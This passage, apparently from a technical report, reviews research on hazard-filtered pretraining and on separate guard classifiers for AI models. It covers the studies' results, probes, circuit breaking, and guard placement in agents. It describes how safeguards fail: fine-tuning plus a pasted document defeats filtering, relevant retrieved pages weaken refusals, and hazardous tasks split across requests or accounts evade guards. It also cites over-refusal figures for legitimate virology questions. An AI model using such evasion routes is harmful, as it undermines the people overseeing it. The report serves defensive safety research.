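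Shilov and colleagues' fine-tuning tests give a rough estimate of how much training it takes to restore filtered knowledge. They trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia with the biology articles filtered out, then trained the missing biology back in. They measured loss, the error a model makes when predicting text. A model filtered only for biology needed 85 million tokens of biology to match the loss of an unfiltered model, and one also filtered for medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed 92 million. Including the equal amount of other text mixed into each run, restoring biology took about 5% as many tokens as pretraining. If that ratio held for large models, a twin would be a moderate expense for a developer that had already paid for pretraining.

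There are reasons to doubt that it would, because these models were tiny and matching the loss on biology articles is easier than answering a specialist's questions. Shilov and colleagues also cite evidence that models may not learn material added after pretraining as well as material included from the start. A twin made this way might be a mediocre teacher, able to recite the missing facts but not to reason with them.

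Their own method avoids retraining by producing both models in one run. It belongs to a family called gradient routing, which AE Studio's researchers also work on. Before training, the developer reserves a small compartment in the network for the sensitive subject. In the Wikipedia experiment, the compartment held one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Training then treats three groups of text differently:

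- For text labelled as biology, the whole network makes its predictions, but only the compartment's parameters change in response to errors.
- For a sample of text labelled as something else, the compartment is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
- The remaining text, which was 90% of the non-biology articles, trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

At the end, the developer sets the compartment's parameters to zero to obtain the ignorant generator. A copy saved beforehand is the twin.

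A filter's mistakes would do their damage in the third group, because it can contain biology that nobody labelled. Shilov and colleagues found that such text still mostly changes the compartment, because the network has already begun to store the subject there. They measured the effect in a separate experiment with a 64-million-parameter model, using Spanish as the forbidden subject. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After they removed the compartment, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it.

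The method worked well for the model meant to lack hazardous knowledge. After removal, the Wikipedia model predicted biology text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the computation, compared with 4% and 5% for the two filtered models. On general subjects, the method wasted about 5% of the training computation.

With the strictest version of the method, the knowledgeable twin was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation, presumably because such a small compartment had to do nearly all the learning. Looser versions, which also let biology text change some shared parameters, produced a much better twin and still removed most of the biology afterwards. Shilov and colleagues call these findings early, and they measured only loss because their models were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge. The method has produced a convincing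 ignorant model at small scale, but nobody has yet used the knowledgeable twin to teach a guard.

It would also create an unusually small secret to protect. Removal leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so anyone who has the generator's weights needs only the missing compartment to rebuild the twin. If the developer published the generator, only the compartment's secrecy would prevent others from restoring its knowledge of the subject without retraining.

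### The pretraining filter as a hazard detector

A developer that filters its training data builds a detector of hazardous text before it trains the generator. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small general-purpose language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. Experts labelled the documents that contained proxy knowledge or covered general biology, and a language model labelled the ordinary text. Running this classifier took only 0.83% of the computation used to train the generator, because a blocklist had already cleared more than nine in ten documents.

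Rathi and Radford examined what makes such a detector accurate. They trained theirs to mark individual tokens as medical or not, and scored it by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

ModernBERT-Large, with 395 million parameters, scored 0.812 out of a possible 1 on the test set. A pair of models with 122 million parameters between them scored 0.880 after pretraining on educational web pages. One processes text from left to right and the other from right to left, so together they use the context on both sides of a word. Larger versions of the pair scored 0.894. A small detector can therefore work well, provided its training suits the task.

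Pretraining on more medical text did not clearly help. When Rathi and Radford replaced half of the small models' pretraining text with medical papers, F1 rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on the validation set, which they used during development, but fell from 0.880 to 0.877 on the test set. Both changes are small enough to be noise. The validation set consisted largely of academic papers and the test set entirely of web pages, so the added medical papers may have helped only with similar text. The result is mildly encouraging for the idea of a guard that recognizes a hazard without detailed knowledge of it, though spotting medical words is much easier than deciding whether an answer would help someone do harm.

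To reduce the need for reliable labels, they also trained a stronger detector on text that a weak detector had labeled imperfectly. The stronger detector outperformed the weak one when the labels applied to single tokens, but did worse when they applied to whole documents. A developer with few reliable examples may therefore get more out of them by labeling the dangerous passages within each answer than by labeling whole answers.

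The filter cannot serve as the guard without changes, because it learned to recognize a topic in documents, and a guard has to recognize misuse in conversations. False alarms also do much less harm in a filter than in a guard. Suppose a classifier catches 98% of hazardous items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Throwing away 1% of harmless documents barely affects a generator. If one request in 10,000 is hazardous, the same classifier used as a guard would turn away about a hundred harmless requests for every hazardous one.

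The filter is more useful as a first stage or as a source of labels. It can rank the discarded documents so that a teacher starts with the most relevant ones, and it can check whether a synthetic answer is on the forbidden subject. Using it this way passes its blind spots on to the guard, so the developer would still want some examples that the filter didn't help choose.

### Trained on correct answers, facing wrong ones

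Whichever teacher writes the examples, they will mostly be fluent and correct, because that is the purpose of using a knowledgeable teacher. The guard is then used with a generator that seldom writes such text. Sharma and colleagues did not test their guards with a generator trained without hazardous knowledge, so the effects of this mismatch described below are inferred.

Rathi and Radford's sample answers show that models trained on filtered data can be wrong in different ways. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly answered that it comes from contaminated food. A model trained with whole medical documents removed named Salmonella and other germs that do not cause botulism, in the tone of a health leaflet. A model trained with individual medical tokens masked replied, "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media can all contribute to the development of botulism."

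If botulism were a forbidden subject, a guard would probably block the answer about Salmonella, because it closely resembles a correct one, and might well pass the answer about bullying. Neither decision would do much harm. An answer that gets one important fact right among several errors is more worrying. A guard trained on complete, well-organized answers might give it a low hazard score, and a knowledgeable attacker could pick out the useful part.

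Sharma and colleagues, however, suggest that weaker answers look more suspicious and are easier to catch. Their output classifiers did better than expected against unfamiliar attacks, many of which had also made the generator's answers less competent. But they also suggest that the answers may not have been unfamiliar to the output classifier, and they did not distinguish between the two explanations.

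The obvious remedy is to give the guard's training requests to the generator that lacks hazardous knowledge and add its answers to the training set. These answers are easy to collect but harder to label. Labelling them by topic needs no expertise, but it teaches the guard to block nonsense. Labelling them by usable content needs a judge who can tell which parts of a bad answer are true, so the knowledgeable teacher is needed again. The rubrics of key facts could help, although Sharma and colleagues found that they sometimes failed to distinguish general knowledge from actionable detail.

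Deliberately corrupted text is another possible source. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with errors that a non-expert would not notice. They tried to teach the generator falsehoods by training it on this text, but failed. The training often raised their filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge instead. The text might be more useful for training a guard, as examples of answers that look right but are wrong. A developer should still handle it as hazardous, because training on it can raise those scores.

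The generator's answers are most like the teacher's when a user supplies the documents that were left out of the generator's training. The guard is therefore best prepared for these exchanges, where it also matters most.

### The hazardous assets a developer now holds

A developer that builds a guard this way ends up with several things that its generator was meant to do without. Some are optional, such as the compartment, which exists only if the developer uses Shilov and colleagues' method.

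| Asset | What a thief would gain | When the developer needs it again |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher model (helpful-only model or twin) | Answers to forbidden questions, with follow-up help | Whenever the rules or the tests change |
| Removable compartment | The twin, if the thief also has the generator's weights | Whenever the twin runs |
| Synthetic dataset | Finished dangerous answers and working attacks | Each time the guard is retrained |
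| Test rubrics | Short lists of the facts that matter most | Each time the guard is tested |
| Discarded documents | A partly sorted library, much of it harmless or already public | For a new twin or new examples |
| Filter and its labelled documents | A tool for finding hazardous text in any large collection | Each pretraining run |
| Guard weights | Practice material for evading the guard, and perhaps some ability to write hazardous text | Constantly, on live servers |

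The teacher would do the most harm if it leaked, but it can stay on an isolated machine and run only when someone needs new examples. The guard has to run on every exchange, so its weights are on servers connected to the public service. A cautious developer could delete the teacher and the dataset after training the guard, but would then have to rebuild them before retraining the guard against a new kind of misuse. This would slow retraining, and quick retraining is one of the main reasons for having a separate guard.

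## Experiments on filtered models: what is left for the guard to do

How strict the guard must be depends on how much hazardous knowledge the generator retains after filtering. Three teams have measured this by training language models from scratch, with and without data on a sensitive subject, and testing which questions about it the filtered models could still answer.

### A 6.9-billion-parameter model without biothreat papers

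O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a general web collection, and the last 50 billion included a larger share of instructions and specialist material. They trained only until the unfiltered model could answer about half of the WMDP-Bio questions, and used the rest of their compute to train filtered versions. They repeated a little of the data for each filtered model so that it trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

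The strong and weak filters each removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase. In the last phase, the strong filter removed 9.36%. The weak filter, which used a classifier to check flagged documents, removed 4.96%.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models closed-book in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the model receives a question with four possible answers and picks one. In the cloze format, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as its choice. The cloze format is harder because the model never receives the four answers together and so cannot compare them.

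| Model | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, cloze | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | – |

Filtering did little harm to general ability. The higher average score with the weak filter comes almost entirely from one reading test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model. Each biothreat test has about a thousand questions, so the small gaps between the two filters could be mostly chance.

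In a summary of the work, O'Brien and colleagues describe the best filtered models as near random chance, but this fits only the cloze scores. The multiple-choice scores are still 9 or 10 points above chance. Some of that gap may come from real knowledge in documents that the filter missed, and some from skill at eliminating implausible options. O'Brien and colleagues suspected the second when their attack on the models' internal activations raised multiple-choice scores but not cloze scores. They suggest that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

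Prompt-based attacks, such as showing the model 16 solved questions before asking a new one, also recovered little knowledge in the cloze format. A guard's worst failure is letting such a prompt through, but here the model had little hidden knowledge for the prompt to bring out.

### Removing words instead of documents

When developers filter out whole documents, they must either lose an article on hydroponic farming that mentions salmonella once, for example, or keep the mention. Rathi and Radford tried removing only the sensitive tokens. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, with medicine as the subject to remove.

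The researchers needed examples of medical tokens to train their filter. To get them, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which a person can name. They picked out 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly. They then spread the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600 features, so that the filter could catch a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of only its last word.

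Token filtering gave a better trade-off than document filtering. Rathi and Radford trained a series of 521-million-parameter models, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token-filtered models remained better than document-filtered ones at predicting biology papers, the closest permitted subject.

The researchers expressed the overall effect as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the computation, the slowdown is 30. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal, which replaces each medical token with a blank. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

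Shilov and colleagues' results give the document-filtering figure some independent support. Their models trained on filtered Wikipedia predicted biology about as well as ordinary models trained with 4% or 5% of the computation, a 20- to 25-fold slowdown. The 7,000-fold figure is less certain because it appears to rest on extending a trend line beyond the data. In this kind of training, computation grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so 7,000 times less computation corresponds to a model of about 20 million parameters, while the smallest model in the series had 61 million.

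A slowdown also measures how well a model predicts text, which differs from how well it answers questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. Rathi and Radford then had Claude Sonnet 4 grade free answers to common health questions. Token filtering made the answers about 10 times less often correct and 4 times less coherent and relevant according to the paper's text, but up to 20 times less often correct and 3 times less coherent and relevant according to the caption for the same results. Document filtering had a milder effect. Answers to ordinary, non-medical requests did not get much worse.

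These results depend on good labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's decisions, even a small rise in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove far more text, but this makes the model less capable overall. A developer filtering weapons science would probably start with worse labels than one filtering medicine, which is well documented and has plenty of examples to learn from.

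### Anthropic's smaller effect

Chen and colleagues filtered text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data, but their filter removed less of the target knowledge than O'Brien and colleagues' did. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 8 or 9 points on O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice test.

Much of the difference disappears once guessing is taken out. Chen and colleagues score a filtered model by the share of its above-chance accuracy that survives:

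share left = (filtered score − chance) / (unfiltered score − chance).

Their unfiltered model scored 33.7%, only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little hazardous knowledge for filtering to remove. Filtering left 5.8 of those points, or about two thirds. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' filters left 58% and 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance on multiple-choice questions.

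The remaining gap probably reflects how much harmless material each team was willing to remove. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, to miss as little hazardous material as possible. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold at which no harmless ability dropped significantly, including ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the hazard. They could have set a lower threshold and accepted a greater loss of harmless abilities.

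The researchers' choice of classifier shows how hard it is to predict a filter's effect without training a model. They had no labelled documents, so they compared candidate classifiers on text written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written description of the forbidden content, scored best, with an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second step after the small model. The generator trained on the filtered corpus scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. They suggest that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that harm is too subtle a category to specify in a prompt. In the end they used the small model alone.

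### What the scores imply for the guard

In the m × u model, u is the usefulness of an answer that the guard misses, relative to an unfiltered model's answer. No experiment measures u directly, but the share of above-chance accuracy left after filtering is a rough substitute. The table applies this substitute to each study and keeps the earlier residual harm tolerance of 0.02, which corresponds to a 2% miss rate for an unfiltered generator. For Rathi and Radford, the table uses the fall in correct free answers under token filtering.

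| Experiment | Rough estimate of u | Largest tolerable miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, multiple choice | 0.67 | 3% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter, multiple choice | 0.58 | 3.5% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter, multiple choice | 0.50 | 4% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter, cloze | 0.16 | 13% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter, cloze | 0 | Any |
| Rathi and Radford, free answers | 0.05 to 0.10 | 20% to 40% |

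The estimates vary so much that a developer could use them to justify almost any guard. The format of the test affects them more than the strength of the filter does, since the estimate for the model with the weak filter is 0.50 in one format and 0.16 in the other. A cautious developer would plan for the higher figures, at which the guard can miss only one and a half to two times as much as it could around an ordinary model.

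Tests that use single questions may overstate u for long tasks. Suppose a filtered model can supply half as many of the relevant facts as an unfiltered one, and a user needs three unrelated facts to make progress. The filtered model is then an eighth as likely to supply all three. Filtering helps less if the user can look up whichever fact is missing, and users who know which fact is missing are the more dangerous ones.

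Measuring u by correct answers may also understate it, because a wrong answer can contain usable detail. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) tested this for RMU, a method that suppresses a subject after training, using WMDP-Bio questions without the answer options. The treated model answered 8.4% correctly and the untreated model 42.7%, which would put u at about 0.20. But at least one of three AI judges found actionable detail, such as procedures or quantities, in 13.8% of the treated model's answers and 45.0% of the untreated model's, which puts u at about 0.31. On the 142 questions whose correct answer was itself actionable, u rises to 0.44.

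RMU differs from hazard filtering, and a judge may not know whether a quantity in an answer is right. Still, the guard's makers shouldn't assume that an answer is harmless because it would get a failing grade on an exam. Nobody appears to have graded a filtered model's answers in this way.

All these filtered models were also weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model got about half of the WMDP-Bio questions right, while the 14-billion-parameter model that Lee and colleagues started from got 79.2%. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with size in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. O'Brien, writing about models with published weights, expects that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities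 improve". A large model can also infer more from permitted science than a small one can. If filtering does become less effective as models improve, u will rise with each generation unless the filters improve too, and the guard will have to become stricter to compensate.

None of these studies varied the strength of the filter and the strength of a separate guard together. O'Brien and colleagues have released most of what a direct test would need, including the unfiltered model, the strong and weak versions, and an extra-weak version whose filter removed 0.94% of documents in the first phase and 2.02% in the last. Someone could put the same guard around all four models, set it to several thresholds, and grade the answers that get through. They would first have to train the models to hold a conversation, which O'Brien and colleagues did not do.

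### Guards that read the generator's activations

A guard need not read text at all. As a language model processes each token, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, which represent what it has made of the text so far. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

s = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations at one token, w is a list of weights and b a constant, both learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. The generator has already computed h, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. Rathi and Radford note that probes have improved on classifiers that read only text, and some developers already use them in production.

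Those probes run on models trained on the hazardous subject. A filtered generator was not, and a probe on it can use only the distinctions the generator makes. Rathi and Radford used linear probes to show that their filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text. The small gap between filtered and unfiltered models closed as the models grew.

The probes on filtered models did poorly at identifying which of two medical fields, neurology or infectious disease, each token came from. This task is hard for every model because many words in a neurology paper could appear in any paper, but the probes on unfiltered models did better at it.

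Rathi and Radford explain both results by familiarity. A filtered model has seen almost no medical text, so medical words produce activations unlike those of the text it trained on. A probe can detect that difference even if the model understands no medicine. But neurology and infectious disease are unfamiliar in much the same way, because training never required the model to learn what separates them, so a probe has no such distinction to detect.

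A guard of this kind would flag a whole subject but fail to separate harmful questions from harmless ones within it. If the filter had removed virology, the probe could probably detect a question about viruses, but it might give a student's question about how vaccines work much the same score as a question about making a virus more dangerous. The developer would then have to block both or allow both.

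Blocking both does less harm in closed-book use, because the generator has no good answer to the student's question either, and a refusal may serve the student better than a fluent mistake. Rathi and Radford make a similar point about training the generator itself to refuse, which only requires it to recognize questions it cannot answer. They fine-tuned their models to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model learned the distinction poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. This may be because document filtering leaves stray medical words in other texts, which would make unfamiliar questions harder to tell from familiar ones.

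This matters more when the user supplies documents, because a filtered generator can use biological text in its prompt. A student who pastes in a textbook chapter on vaccines could get a good answer, and so could someone who pastes in a more dangerous paper. The guard needs to tell these two users apart, and a probe on the filtered generator is poorly suited to this. The supplied text might help the generator form the missing distinction, but Rathi and Radford did not test their probes on prompts with supplied documents.

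A probe on a filtered generator therefore works best for flagging exchanges about the subject as a whole. A separate guard trained on the subject can then check only the flagged exchanges, which keeps most of the saving in computation.

### Whether drawing fine lines takes knowledge

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* raised the same issue before anyone had filtered weapons science on this scale, linking filtering to poorer recognition of toxic text. Kenneth Li and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). In Lee and colleagues' summary, training on more toxic text made a model's internal representation of toxicity more separate from its representations of other things, which made toxicity easier to control afterwards.

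*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering could make a model less safe. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of web text and taught each to refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken such training, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The success rate was 38.8% for the model trained on raw web text and 43.8% for the one trained only on the safest text. Adding harmful texts rewritten with explanations of their risks lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals lowered it further to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%.

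O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between propensity and knowledge reconciles their findings with those of Maini and colleagues. Maini and colleagues measured whether a model goes along with a harmful request, which takes no special knowledge, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it knows specific facts. The same model could show both effects, complying more readily but knowing less. For a developer with a separate guard, the generator would then try to answer more hazardous requests, but each answer would be less useful to the attacker.

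The distinction settles what the generator can write, but not how well a model can judge requests within a hazardous subject. Lee and colleagues study that judgment in their main experiment, using a method called token inoculation that deliberately keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model. They train a finished chatbot further on biology papers, putting a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune it to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. The company running the service never supplies the marker, so users should get refusals.

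The comparison with ordinary refusal training is informative because both models had the same refusal examples, and only one also learned the hazardous answers. When the models wrote free answers, the inoculated one refused 87.9% of hazardous questions and 30.1% of questions from a general virology exam. The other refused 94.7% and 48.2%. Lee and colleagues summarize this kind of result as refusal selectivity:

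selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on benign questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions).

With virology as the benign set, these figures give selectivities of about 0.66 and 0.49. Learning the answers made refusals more precise, but the model that had learned them still refused nearly a third of legitimate virology questions.

Lee and colleagues then varied how much the model knew by changing the share of correct answers in the hazardous part of the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%, in five steps with five runs planned at each. Afterwards they supplied the marker to see how much hazardous knowledge each model could still show. Models that retained more of it tended to refuse more selectively. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly, was 0.54 across 24 runs and 0.68 with longer written answers.

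This is moderate evidence that knowledge helps a model make fine distinctions. A correlation of 0.54 leaves plenty of room for other influences, such as the way the experiment lowered the model's knowledge. Lee and colleagues trained it on wrong answers, which may also have taught it to treat hazardous questions inconsistently. All the runs also began with a model that already knew the subject well, and a model that had never read the hazardous papers might behave differently.

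The experiment also tests how a model refuses requests made to it, so it doesn't show how a separate guard would perform. If the result also holds for separate guards, it favours a guard with detailed hazardous knowledge over a small topic detector, and it adds to the doubts about using probes on a generator that lacks this knowledge. It gives no reason to put the knowledge back into the generator, because in the two-model design the generator doesn't have to screen requests. To test whether a separate guard needs such knowledge, researchers would have to train several guards with different amounts of it, pair each with the same filtered generator, and compare how many legitimate questions they block at the same miss rate.

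## Experiments with hazardous material supplied in context

Hazard filtering keeps facts out of a model's parameters, but the model can still use information in its prompt. Every training document gives a model practice at using earlier text, and O'Brien and colleagues' filters left most documents in place, so their filtered models had almost as much of this practice as the unfiltered one. A model that never trained on a paper about a virus may therefore still answer questions about the paper when a user pastes it in.

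*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model's parameters and suppressing it in the model's answers. Hazard filtering removes information from the parameters, but it can't suppress that information in answers once the model gets it from another source, such as the prompt.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, gave this problem its name. Unlearning means removing knowledge from a model that has already trained on it, and "ununlearning" means putting that knowledge back through the prompt. If M is the original model, M′ the model without the knowledge, and x a question on the forbidden subject, they argue that an attacker can find some context c for which

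M′(c + x) ≈ M(x).

Shumailov and colleagues use tigers as an example. A developer who wants a model to know nothing about tigers can delete every mention of them, but must keep "big", "striped" and "cat" because those words also describe other animals. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about it. An unlearning method can at best match a model that never trained on the material, and even that model could use the user's definition. The researchers conclude that developers will also need to filter requests and answers, and they expect those filters to be imperfect too.

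Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments, and the tiger is a favourable example because it can be defined in a sentence. A laboratory protocol may take several pages, and the attacker has to get it from somewhere.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude wrote from paper abstracts in the WMDP-Bio forget set. Each model answered the questions once closed-book and once open-book, with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

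The filtered model scored close to random chance when tested closed-book, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when tested open-book. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap may exist because a model does best when it can combine what it remembers with what it reads. In the m × u model, this result puts u close to 1 for open-book use.

O'Brien and colleagues compare the test to retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection and adds what it finds to the prompt, except that the search always returns the right passage. This made the reading easier, because real searches also return irrelevant, outdated and contradictory pages. A model with no background in the subject may be worse at deciding which pages to trust, and the test couldn't measure that.

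It is also unclear how much understanding the questions required. O'Brien and colleagues wanted questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the abstract to hand, but their instructions to Claude asked for challenging questions that would need solid background knowledge even with the paper open. Depending on which kind Claude mostly wrote, the test shows either that the filtered models can reason about biology they have never studied or only that they can match an option to a sentence in the supplied text.

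### Circuit breaking and the combined attack

Circuit breaking did what filtering could not. It is a form of extra training, applied after pretraining, that disrupts the way a model processes a chosen subject. Let h be the original model's activations on a piece of text and h′ the retrained model's activations on the same text. The training has two aims:

- On harmless text, keep h′ close to h.
- On hazardous text, make h′ orthogonal to h, so that h′ · h = 0.

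The later layers learned to work with h, so if h′ has nothing in common with it, they have little information to produce an answer from. O'Brien and colleagues made h′ unlike h by training adapters, which are small add-on components, at six of the model's layers. In a second version they added latent adversarial training, which repeatedly perturbs the model's activations to provoke hazardous output and trains the model to withstand the perturbations.

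With either version of circuit breaking added, the filtered models were less likely to answer the open-book questions correctly, even though the answer was in the prompt. The models lost little general ability. But O'Brien and colleagues measured general ability without supplying documents, so their results don't show whether a circuit-broken model can still help a student with a harmless virology chapter.

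Circuit breaking is also fragile. Further training on Wikipedia text with no biothreat material in it quickly undid circuit breaking, but left the filtered models' scores on biothreat questions unchanged. Filtering fails instead when someone supplies a document containing the hazardous material.

An attacker can both fine-tune a model and supply a document in the prompt, and none of the models withstood the combination. Fine-tuning disables the circuit breaking, and the document provides the facts. O'Brien and colleagues' standard fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. It used the same set of papers that supplied the abstracts, so the attacked models may have been trained on some of the answers before the test. That overlap probably matters little, since the open-book prompt already contained the answer.

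In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training corpus and also used gradient ascent during pretraining, which adjusts a model to predict the unwanted text less accurately. To match an unfiltered model's predictions, an attacker fine-tuning their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much text from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, as with filtering alone. This slows attackers who use fine-tuning to put the knowledge back into the parameters. In the combined attack, however, the document supplies the knowledge, and fine-tuning only has to restore the model's willingness or ability to use it.

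When the weights are closed, an outsider can fine-tune the generator only if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service or someone steals the weights. Circuit breaking is therefore a plausible extra layer for a hosted chatbot, though it makes the generator worse at understanding text about the subject, for honest and dishonest users alike.

### When the user could have read the document anyway

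O'Brien and colleagues qualify the open-book result. If a model can find a hazardous document with a search tool, a person can use the same tool, so the model probably gives that person little extra help. Their own test fits this well, because each question needed only one abstract, and a non-expert with the abstract was meant to need no help.

The qualification is less convincing for an agent, a system in which a model plans a task, calls tools and acts on the results over many steps. A person without training may not know what to search for or how to interpret the results. Mistakes also accumulate. If a task depends on reading ten papers correctly, someone who gets each paper right 70% of the time gets all ten right about 3% of the time, while an agent that gets each one right 95% of the time succeeds about 60% of the time. These figures are invented and treat mistakes as independent, but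 they show how an advantage on one document can become much larger over ten.

Small losses from filtering would accumulate in the same way. If a filtered agent reads each paper correctly 93% of the time instead of 95%, its chance of reading all ten correctly falls from 60% to 48%. The small open-book gap that O'Brien and colleagues found could therefore matter more on long tasks than it did on their test.

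Experiments on retrieval have mostly measured how readily models comply with harmful requests. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that safety scores on two benchmarks fell when models gained access to retrieval. This held for Google's Gemma models from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Larger models were generally safer, but they also became less safe when turned into agents.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) examines which retrieved documents lead models to give harmful answers. In every model tested, harmful answers were most frequent when one of the documents contained the harmful answer, even if the documents came from Wikipedia. Documents without the requested information had mixed effects. Irrelevant harmless documents produced the safest behaviour overall, so a long prompt is not enough by itself to make a model unsafe.

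A relevant page can also weaken a model's refusals even when the page was written to discourage harm. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* that pages with warnings or risk disclaimers raised harmful compliance by 25% on average, compared with no retrieval. Compliance stayed elevated despite several defences in the retrieval pipeline. They see no easy solution, because relevance also makes retrieval useful.

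None of the three was designed to test a generator trained without knowledge of the hazard. Such a generator might become more likely to comply after reading a page of warnings, but it would still lack the facts. A page that contained the answer would overcome the refusal and supply the missing facts. A separate guard should be less vulnerable to this effect than the generator's own refusals, because its decision doesn't depend on how likely the generator is to comply. It might still be partly vulnerable if it reads the retrieved pages itself.

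### Where a guard can stand

A guard around a plain chatbot checks the request and the answer. A developer can place guards at more points in an agent. The entries below are deductions from the text that passes through each point, not measurements.

| Position | What the guard reads | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User uploads | The supplied document and the request that came with it | Pages the agent finds for itself; material the user spreads over several sessions |
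| Retrieved pages | Each page before the generator reads it | Facts already in the generator; harmless pages that become hazardous in combination |
| Tool calls | The search terms, code or orders that the agent is about to send | The result; the purpose behind an ordinary-looking call |
| Intermediate reasoning | The agent's written plan and the way it connects its sources | Anything the model works out without writing it down |
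| Final answer | Everything the user receives as text | Harm the agent has already done through its tools; answers that make sense only alongside documents the guard hasn't read |

A guard on uploads and retrieved pages suits this design particularly well because it continues the hazard filtering after release, keeping hazardous documents out of the prompt as the original filter kept them out of training. The same classifier could do both jobs, since both involve classifying documents. False alarms do less harm on a retrieved page than on a user's question, since the agent can usually read another page instead. They do more harm on an upload, because the user wanted help with that document.

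The same guard would achieve much less around a model trained on unfiltered data, because that model may answer from memory when the guard blocks a page on a dangerous subject. A model trained without the hazardous knowledge has nowhere else to get the facts. However, a single classifier used both to filter the training data and to screen pages would miss the same kinds of material in both.

Tool calls could be more informative to a guard when the generator lacks hazardous knowledge. The generator has to look up basic facts that an ordinary model would have learned in training, and its search terms would expose the subject early. Tool calls are also the last point at which a guard can stop an agent from running code or ordering supplies, because those actions have already happened by the time the guard reads the final answer.

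Of the five, only the final answer covers everything the user is told, wherever the facts came from. But suppose a user uploads a procedure and is told that the fourth step should come before the third. That sentence is harmless on its own, yet it may be the most valuable help the user could get. To classify it correctly, the guard has to process the uploaded procedure along with the answer.

Hazards spread over many ordinary steps are even harder to detect. For example, if the chatbot that must not give medical advice runs as an agent, a user could ask it in separate requests to fetch the data sheet for a compound, multiply a figure in milligrams per kilogram by 70, and set a reminder every eight hours. Each request could come from a chemistry student or a busy office worker. Together they produce a dosing plan, which only a guard that reads the whole session can recognize. Even that guard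 fails if the user splits the steps between accounts.

Checking each step separately also increases false alarms. A guard that wrongly stops 0.5% of harmless steps would interrupt about 18% of harmless forty-step tasks, again treating the errors as independent. A developer could use the single-step checks only to raise a score, and let a slower guard that reads the full log decide whether to stop the task. This would interrupt fewer harmless tasks, but an agent might complete a harmful action before the slower guard finished.

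### Knowledge bases for vetted users

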